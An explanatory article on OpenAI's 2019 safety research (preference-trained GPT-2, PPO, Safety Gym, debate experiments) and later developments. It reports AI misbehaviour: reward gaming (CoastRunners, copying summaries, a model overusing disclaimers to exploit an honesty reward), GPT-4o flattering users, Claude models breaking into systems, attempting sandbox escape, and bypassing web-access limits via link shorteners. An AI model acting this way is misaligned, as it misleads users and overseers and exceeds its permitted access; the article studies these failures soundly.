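# OpenAI's safety and policy research in 2019: human preferences, social science, safe exploration and cooperation

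## OpenAI in 2019 and the training methods its researchers used

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI, a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), published four works on how to make AI systems safe. On February 19, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* introduced a paper in which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked social scientists to help find out how reliably people can judge AI systems. In July Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, and looked for ways rivals might cooperate. In September, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported an experiment in which they trained a language model on people's choices between texts. In November, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement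 Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring how much harm an AI system does while it learns.

Several of these people have since left OpenAI. In 2021 Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. He runs the company, which Askell also joined. Irving moved to DeepMind and later to the British government's AI Security Institute.

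### The company that year

On February 14 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text and so can write whole passages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and was trained on 8 million web pages. The company withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and released a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, so that outsiders could study each before the next appeared. OpenAI released the full model on November 5, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported.

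Some researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 despite the delay, although none had publicly released a full-size model. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version for their experiment.

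OpenAI, which had employed most of its staff through a nonprofit, also changed its legal form. On March 11 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money, because OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and salaries. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. The new company had around 100 employees, in groups for capabilities, safety and policy, and it restated a promise to stop competing in some circumstances. On July 22 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. To cover its costs, OpenAI (2019) planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as preferred partner, instead of building a product. Askell and colleagues therefore wrote about commercial pressure on safety while working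 at a company that was taking on investors.

### Reinforcement learning

The two experiments that year, on language and on simulated robots, both used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, observes its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which in these experiments was a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Over thousands or millions of attempts, training makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than usual and less probable if they led to less. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble widgets, which may begin by flailing at random and could injure people nearby. For a language model, the action is the next word or piece of a word,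 and the reward arrives once the text is complete.

How far to change the policy after each batch of attempts is a delicate matter. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that repeated updates on the same batch often changed a policy so much that they ruined it. Their remedy, known as PPO, removes the incentive for large steps. Let $q$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\hat A$ be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation. For each action PPO maximises

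$$\min\left(q\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right),$$

where "clip" means that values of $q$ outside the range count as the nearest end of it, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time. Raising that to 12% improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing more. For a bad action the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 8%. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way: if a bad action has become much more probable, the whole loss counts, and training has every reason to undo it.

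Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any restraint, it was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. PPO is also simple to program, and it soon became what OpenAI called its "default reinforcement learning algorithm". Researchers still build on it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same clipped objective as background to its own method.

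### Why the reward is the hard part

PPO trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward, so the result depends on whether that reward reflects what people want. OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race and trained an agent to maximise the score. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished, but still scored about 20% more than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025). The training had worked correctly, since the agent had learned to score highly. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to show how intermediate rewards, added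 to encourage an agent, can change which behaviour is optimal.

A better scoring rule would have corrected the boat's behaviour, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what formula would identify a well-scrambled egg. A person can recognise one at a glance, but reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch.

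### Learning the reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues got round this by training a second network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer. Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted, producing clips of its behaviour one to two seconds long. People compared pairs of clips and marked which they preferred, or marked that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. The reward model learned from all the choices so far, and its scores were used as the reward to train the policy further.

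The model gives each output a score, and the scores determine a probability. If outputs A and B have scores $A$ and $B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+e^{B}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, this comes to $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73% because only the difference matters, so the researchers rescaled the scores to a fixed average. The formula goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, and Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, that loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them.

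People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and limits how much any single odd answer can distort the scores.

The method needed little human time. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, the system never received the true reward, only contractors' judgments. The contractors read a description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no one had a reward formula. Collecting comparisons online, so that people kept rating the policy's newest behaviour during training, also helped. Otherwise the policy could exploit weaknesses in the reward model, much as the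 CoastRunners agent exploited the game's score.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using PPO instead of the older algorithms that Christiano and colleagues had used. They asked each labeler, a person paid to compare outputs, to pick the best of four texts, so that reading a prompt once yielded more than one comparison. The formula extends directly to four texts. The chance of picking a text is $e$ to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four. A text with a score of 2 against three with a score of 1 would be picked 48% of the time. They had also tried asking people for an absolute number, but found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently.

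### Penalties, fixed and adaptive

A reward model is reliable only for texts somewhat like those it learned from. To keep the policy in that region Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model's text becomes less likely under the original model. (KL, for Kullback–Leibler, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The reward for answering a prompt with a particular text became

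$$R = r - \beta\,(\ln p - \ln p_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the text, $p$ the probability that the model under training gives to that text after that prompt, $p_0$ the probability that the original model gives to it, and $\beta$ the size of the penalty. If a text scores 2, the trained model is 20 times as likely to write it as the original was, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the deduction is 0.3 and the reward 1.7.

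The same value of $\beta$ led to quite different amounts of drift in different runs, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target for drift and adjusted $\beta$ to meet it. They raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when drift was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% when drift was below. Schulman and colleagues had tried a cruder method as an alternative to clipping, in which the weight of the penalty doubled or halved. Their penalty measured the distance from the policy just before the update rather than from an original model.

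The same choice arises when the goal is to limit harm. Ray and colleagues studied safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm. Their method counts unsafe events separately from the reward. This count is called the cost, and the designer sets a limit on it. An invented example shows the difficulty with simply subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. Policy A has a reward of 20 and a cost of 60, policy B has a reward of 12 and a cost of 20, and the limit is 25, so B is acceptable and A is not. A third policy stands still and has zero reward and zero cost.

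| Penalty per unit of cost | Policy A | Policy B | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −22 | −2 | 0 |

Training ends in the unsafe policy with a penalty of 0.1 and in the policy the designer wants with a penalty of 0.3, with the switch at 0.2. Above 0.6, the best policy is to do nothing. The table shows these thresholds, but the designer does not have it and can discover the reward and cost of each possible policy only through training. This was Ray and colleagues' main objection to fixed penalties, and they pointed to earlier experiments in which the penalties had been too small or too severe.

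An adaptive penalty is instead based on the limit, rising while cost exceeds it and falling while cost is below it. Suppose each step changes the penalty by a thousandth of the gap between cost and limit. Starting from 0.1, policy A exceeds the limit by 35, so the penalty rises by 0.035 a step and passes 0.2 after three steps. Training then switches to B, which is 5 under the limit, and the penalty falls by 0.005 a step until A scores better again. In the long run there is one step with A for every seven with B, and the average cost is exactly 25. Real policies change gradually and need not alternate like this, but the example shows that the penalty reacts to harm that has already happened and that an average within the limit can include periods well above it. Ray and colleagues therefore measured the cost over the whole of training as well as the cost of the finished policy.

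### The formal statement

Constrained reinforcement learning is training for the highest reward among policies whose expected cost stays within the limit. In symbols, the best policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C} J_r(\pi), \qquad \Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\ i=1,\dots,k\}.$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is its expected total cost of the $i$-th kind, and $d_i$ is the limit on that cost. $\Pi_C$ is the set of policies that stay within every limit. In the example, this set contains B and standing still, and B is chosen because it has the higher reward, without anyone having to decide how much reward would offset a given harm. Safety Gym's experiments used a single cost, which was 1 for any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. The adaptive penalty is a Lagrangian method for solving this problem. Training adjusts the policy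 to maximise $J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$ and adjusts the penalty $\lambda \ge 0$ to minimise the same quantity.

Ray and colleagues took the definition from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and proposed it as a common standard for a field in which every group had its own tests. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), with Achiam as lead author, had already used it, and *CSPO* (2026) states the problem in the same way. However, the definition limits only the average cost. A policy with a cost of zero in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 25. Where that is unacceptable, a designer can limit the probability of a very high-cost episode or the expected cost of the worst few per cent of episodes.

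Ray and colleagues also addressed a more basic objection, that somebody still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, just as OpenAI got the boat's reward wrong. They agreed that costs need specifying, but said a system could learn them from human comparisons, as it learns rewards. They conjectured that learned costs would transfer between tasks better than learned rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Neither 2019 experiment combined a learned reward with a cost limit, and OpenAI listed the combination as an open problem when it released Safety Gym.

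## Training on human preferences and within safety limits: two experiments

### Teaching GPT-2 a style

Ziegler and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 two kinds of task. In the first, it continued a short book excerpt by a sentence or so. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation or, in a separate run, the most vividly descriptive one. In the second, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. The labelers worked through Scale AI, a company that supplies data labelled by people, and learned the task from the researchers' written instructions and example comparisons.

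Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from GPT-2 too, and trained the policy on 2 million outputs. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the mood or the detail of a continuation, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic as well as to limit drift.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model gives a text 1.5. If the logarithm of $p/p_0$ is 5, the penalty subtracts 0.5 and leaves 1.0. If it is 20, the penalty subtracts 2.0 and leaves −0.5, which is worse than the average score of zero for texts from the original model. A log ratio of 20 means that the text has become about 485 million times as likely. A summary of 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) reaches that ratio if each token becomes only 31% more likely.

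The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form. It takes the original model's probability for each text, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the score, and rescales:

$$p^* \propto p_0\, e^{r/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value for news articles, a text that scores 0.23 higher than another gains a factor of 10 in relative probability. With $\beta$ at 0.03, the value for Reddit posts, the same difference produces a factor of more than 2,000. A small error in the reward model can therefore greatly change what the policy writes.

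On the style tasks, labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original by 88% to 12% for happy continuations and by 86% to 14% for descriptive ones. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave about the same results. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score well on an automatic classifier that distinguished positive product reviews from negative ones. Even for something as simple as cheerfulness, labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to the classifier-trained model, by 77% to 23%.

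### When to ask the labelers

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline data collection. In online collection, they retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. In offline collection, people rate only the original model's outputs, before training starts. This is simpler, but the reward model never learns from the policy's newer texts.

Choosing between online and offline training made no real difference for the style tasks. For summaries, labelers preferred the online model to the offline one by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. These figures are rough because each compares single training runs, and runs vary a good deal. Labelers even preferred the Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%.

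Online collection was also hard to manage. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training stopped the whole process, and Scale had to return labels quickly, which made them harder to check. By the time Scale noticed a labeler's poor work, some of those labels might already have affected the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to work in batches, collecting labels, training the reward model, holding it fixed while training the policy, and then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs. This leaves enough time to check each batch, and the reward model is still trained on recent outputs.

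### Summaries that copied

The model trained online on 60,000 labels produced summaries that labelers liked very much. The table gives the share of articles on which it won and lost. The supervised model in the second row learned to imitate human-written summaries.

| Preference-trained model against | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% to 4% | 91% to 9% |
| Supervised model | 97% to 3% | 80% to 20% |
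| Human-written summaries | 96% to 4% | 84% to 16% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% to 55% | 40% to 60% |

Ziegler and colleagues found the result in the third row worrying, and the fourth row helps explain it. Their model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It was somewhat selective about which sentences it copied. For example, it rarely copied the opening of a Reddit post that began with "hi" or "hello". But the original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the training may not be the reason.

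Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and found that 26 on Reddit posts and 29 on news contained only statements the source supported. The supervised model managed only 8 and 19 because it paraphrased badly, swapping names or running separate sentences together. Yet it scored higher on ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, so choosing by ROUGE alone would have favoured the less accurate model.

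The instructions partly explain why the model copied. Labelers were told to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but they had no instruction to penalize copying. This does not explain why they preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were saving time by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the article.

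The researchers checked the quality of the labels only afterwards. For two of the tasks, two of the researchers answered 100 questions that five labelers had each already answered. The table shows how often two people picked the same text out of four.

| Pair | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
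| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On the summaries, labelers agreed with each other more than they agreed with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut. The evidence is not strong, because the 38% has a margin of error of five points and all the texts in this check came from the original model, which copied much less. The researchers also disagreed with each other about four times in ten, so some of the disagreement came from the question itself. A labeler choosing among four flawed summaries has to decide whether a grammatical mistake is worse than a missing fact, and honest people will decide differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead, because two people who rank the faults differently may still agree that both are faults.

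The shortcut also affected the test of the finished model, because Scale's labelers made the final comparisons too. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous." High marks showed that the model had learned what labelers rewarded, and a labeling habit that distorted the training would also raise the marks.

In another run, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward the texts people liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. They proposed letting labelers stop a run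 if they saw a problem, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to halt production.

### From summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI changed how it collected data for its next attempt at summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered comparisons in large batches, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. (Choosing between two summaries at random would give 50% agreement.) People again preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, and this time the model was not simply copying.

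Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to requests of all kinds in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained their models, called InstructGPT, to imitate answers that labelers had written, and then trained them on human preferences much as OpenAI had done in 2019. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in nearly the same way.

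OpenAI later used ratings from ChatGPT's users in training as well. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone, including an extra reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably made things worse because people sometimes favour an agreeable answer.

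The checks before release had the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues had described. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because the users liked it. It has since promised to block a release over such problems even when the user tests look good. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the bias in the ratings affected far more people than the copied summaries had.

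Rewards written with the opposite aim can fail in a similar way. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. It had learned to add too many disclaimers. Anthropic noticed in time to go back to an earlier version of the model and change the training tasks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

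### Robots among hazards

GPT-2 could do little harm while it learned because only researchers and labelers read its output, but a robot learning by trial and error can break things from the start. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues simulated three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. The robot had to reach a marked spot, press the right button or push a box to a target. The obstacles were forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

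The 18 environments with safety constraints combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. Nine more have no hazards, so researchers can check that a robot can learn the task at all. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

The experiments compared ordinary PPO, which did not take the cost into account, with methods designed to keep the cost within a limit. The table shows averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1. "Excess cost" is how far the trained policy's cost was above the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost over all of training.

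| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

TRPO is an older algorithm that restricts the size of each update more strictly than PPO. With either algorithm, the adaptive penalty brought costs close to the limit, but the robots lost two-thirds or more of their reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty at every update, earned much more reward, but its costs stayed well over the limit. Ray and colleagues ranked any policy that broke the limit below every policy that met it, so by their standard Constrained Policy Optimization did worse.

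This contradicted Achiam's own 2017 paper on the method. The new version left out a component that had learned to predict failures, so the comparison was not an exact repeat. The researchers also tuned each method by hand and warned that any of them might be capable of better results.

The problem was much harder with Doggo, a robot that also had to learn to walk. Without a safety limit, PPO and TRPO trained it to walk and earn high rewards. With an adaptive penalty, it earned between 0% and 5% of PPO's reward. With Constrained Policy Optimization, it earned 55%, but its excess cost was slightly higher than with PPO, which does nothing to avoid hazards.

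### How safe is "safe"?

The limit in all these experiments was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that averaged exactly the limit would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which allows 2.5 million unsafe ones. Each unsafe step counted the same, whether the robot brushed a vase or ran into a gremlin. This many unsafe steps is acceptable in a simulator, where the purpose is to compare algorithms, but would not be acceptable from a machine working beside people.

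When OpenAI released Safety Gym, it hoped for a self-driving car that could learn to avoid accidents without having any. The methods in the experiments cannot do that because, as Ray and colleagues pointed out, they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Ray and colleagues thought methods that remember past events, or that predict the results of an action before taking it, were more promising.

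A lower limit would not answer the objection that somebody has to say what counts as harm. Ray and colleagues proposed learning costs from people. They argued that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s should make both easier to learn, because the system searches a narrower set of possibilities. They also argued that safety usually has a point beyond which further reductions in cost no longer matter, and that a limit expresses this naturally. The 2019 experiments, which used hand-written costs, did not test these conjectures.

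Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried the combination on a language model in *Safe RLHF*. Their labelers compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked whether each answer was safe. The helpfulness choices trained a reward model, and the harmlessness choices trained a cost model. An adaptive penalty then held the expected cost down while training raised the reward. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, so people's choices can be used to train a workable cost model. However, the limit applied to the average cost, and the cost model depended on labelers just as the reward model did.

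Companies now also try to stop dangerous actions instead of counting them. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks in 2026. It built a classifier for tests that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, and a similar one for training, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

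Ray and colleagues had expected training to move into the real world because human behaviour is hard to simulate. This has partly happened for chatbots. GPT-4o's extra reward came from real users, but during training the model still answered prompts that OpenAI gave it. At Anthropic, training has typically run in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the company's working systems.

The closest recent evidence of what a model may do on live systems comes from outside training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers tests and the company's own use of Claude. It reports that Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the sites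 belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

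## Testing whether people can judge AI arguments

Ziegler and colleagues' labelers rewarded copying even though they had only a few sentences to judge. Irving and Askell had expected people's judgment to be a weak point. In the paper OpenAI had introduced seven months earlier, they argued for studying human judgment with experiments on people before AI systems took on questions too hard for human judges.

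"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" starts from human values, meaning people's full set of detailed preferences rather than general goals such as happiness. Nobody can write these preferences down as rules, because they depend on countless facts about the world and vary between cultures, and because people often cannot explain their own intuitions. An AI system therefore has to learn them by asking people many questions about which action or outcome is better.

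But people answer badly when they are biased, for example towards their own group, or when they lack knowledge. Judging whether an injury was malpractice, for instance, can require expertise in both medicine and law. Other problems, such as designing the best transit system, need more thought than anyone has time for. A system trained on such answers might have no measure of truth apart from what people say is best, so it could learn to mislead them unintentionally.

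Irving and Askell still thought that these cases have a right answer, the one a person would give if they knew their own biases and had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. No one can reach it, so a training method has to approximate it, and experiments are needed to test how well a method does so with real people. Most AI safety researchers knew machine learning but had little training in experiments on people, so Irving and Askell called for social scientists.

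### How debate is meant to work

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, discusses debate more than any other method. Irving had proposed debate with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, developers can train the debaters against each other, much as they train systems to play Go.

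Irving and Askell imagined an assistant that uses debate to help someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no reply, so Bali wins. The first debater might instead have said that Bali is too hot, but the second would have answered that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Or it might have praised Alaska's warm summers, and the second would have pointed out that it is January. A skilled debater chooses the line most likely to win, so if its best line fails, the others would probably have failed too. A short debate can therefore stand in for a much longer examination of the question.

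The hope is that the most convincing argument in a debate will also be the honest one. A judge who could never have found a flaw may recognise it once a debater points it out. But a judge with a strong bias may accept misleading evidence and then reject the correction, and training would produce debaters that exploit this. Irving and Askell had only an intuition that debate would make good judges better and bad judges worse, so that it would work for people above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. The range between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might differ between questions, and they did not know which side of it people were on.

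Irving and Askell took some encouragement from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Tetlock had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals did, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

### People in place of machines

The language models of 2019 could not hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judge. The experimenters choose a question, tell one debater to argue for the truth and the other to lie, and see whom the judge believes. The debaters must first practise and compete, because the aim is to learn whether the winning strategy is honest. If the debaters were beginners, the honest one might win only because the other lied badly. Even with trained debaters, the result might not hold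 if someone later discovered a better way to lie.

The question has to be chosen carefully. The experimenters must know the true answer to tell whether the honest side won. The false answer must be plausible, or even a poor judge would reject it. The debaters must know more than the judge, who could otherwise answer the question alone. The judge also needs some fact to check, so a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. And the liar must not show human signs of lying, such as a change of voice or a slow reply, because an AI system might not show them.

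These requirements conflict. A question with a well-established answer may be too easy, and one with a plausible false answer may be too hard to settle. Experts who know enough to debate a realistic question may have little practice at lying about it. To study ethical bias, researchers often need questions whose answers people disagree about.

Irving and Askell described a few informal trials, which they did not present as data. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. The debaters could draw rectangles on it and say what was inside, and at the end each could reveal one pixel, the only evidence that could not be faked. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until a single pixel could settle it. But the judge could undermine the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible,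 because inventing details that quickly is hard for a human liar but might not be for an AI system.

Two trials used experts in theoretical computer science as debaters and people from outside the field as judges. The first asked whether two classes of computing problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. To hide signs of lying, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little contact with the judge, then showed it to other laypeople. Even the layperson who had been present chose the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake.

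In the second trial, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar claimed that a circuit with $N$ inputs takes roughly $N^2$ steps, while the honest debater said the time probably grows exponentially. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The quote had to be genuine, but anything else they said could be false.

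The deciding issue was the liar's algorithm, which was supposed to shift the computer gradually from a starting state to the solution. In quantum mechanics each state has an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability of finding the computer in that state. Each step of the algorithm subtracted a small amount from the starting state's amplitude and added the same amount to the solution's. Suppose the solution has amplitude 0.1 and the starting state 0.995, giving probabilities of 1% and 99%. Moving 0.001 changes the amplitudes to 0.101 and 0.994, and the probabilities then add up to only 99.8%. The honest debater used the Wikipedia sentence to show that they must always add up to 100%. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would restore the total, and the honest debater answered that the contradiction came before the measurement. All the judges, including several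 who only read the finished transcript, identified the liar.

### When the known answer is only a belief

The honest debater acknowledged that this question had no proven answer, and claimed only a high probability that the time grows like $2^{cn}$ for $n$ inputs, with $c$ below 1/2 and probably above 1/10. Researchers had proved that a quantum computer needs about $2^{n/2}$ steps if it can run the circuit but not look inside it. The honest debater relied on what experts believed about circuits the computer can inspect.

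In October 2026 AI systems showed that a close relative of this belief was false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions on at most three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant $c$ above zero for which every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. An OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a modest factor for the length of the formula,

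$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so it falls below $cn$ for large enough $n$, however small $c$ is. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An Anthropic model independently found the core of another such algorithm with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A quantum computer can run these algorithms too, so the honest debater's estimate is wrong for 3-SAT.

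It has survived for the problem they debated, which allowed any circuit and measured time by the number of inputs. A circuit can be rewritten as a 3-SAT formula, but each gate adds a variable, so a circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with about 10,100 variables. Even with a slightly smaller exponent, solving a formula of that size takes far more work than trying all $2^{100}$ inputs. The new algorithms therefore beat exponential time only for circuits without many more gates than inputs.

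Later work has not closed this gap. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) noted in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a similar hypothesis remains open for formulas whose conditions can be of any length. Such formulas are a simple kind of circuit, so a fast enough algorithm for all circuits would also refute that hypothesis. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the faster method to collections of circuits that each read at most $n^{9/10}$ of the $n$ variables, but not to a single circuit that reads them all.

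The discovery does not make the liar right either. The new running time grows faster than any power of $n$, so it does not come close to $N^2$, even for 3-SAT. OpenAI's algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The liar's own algorithm still breaks the rules of quantum mechanics.

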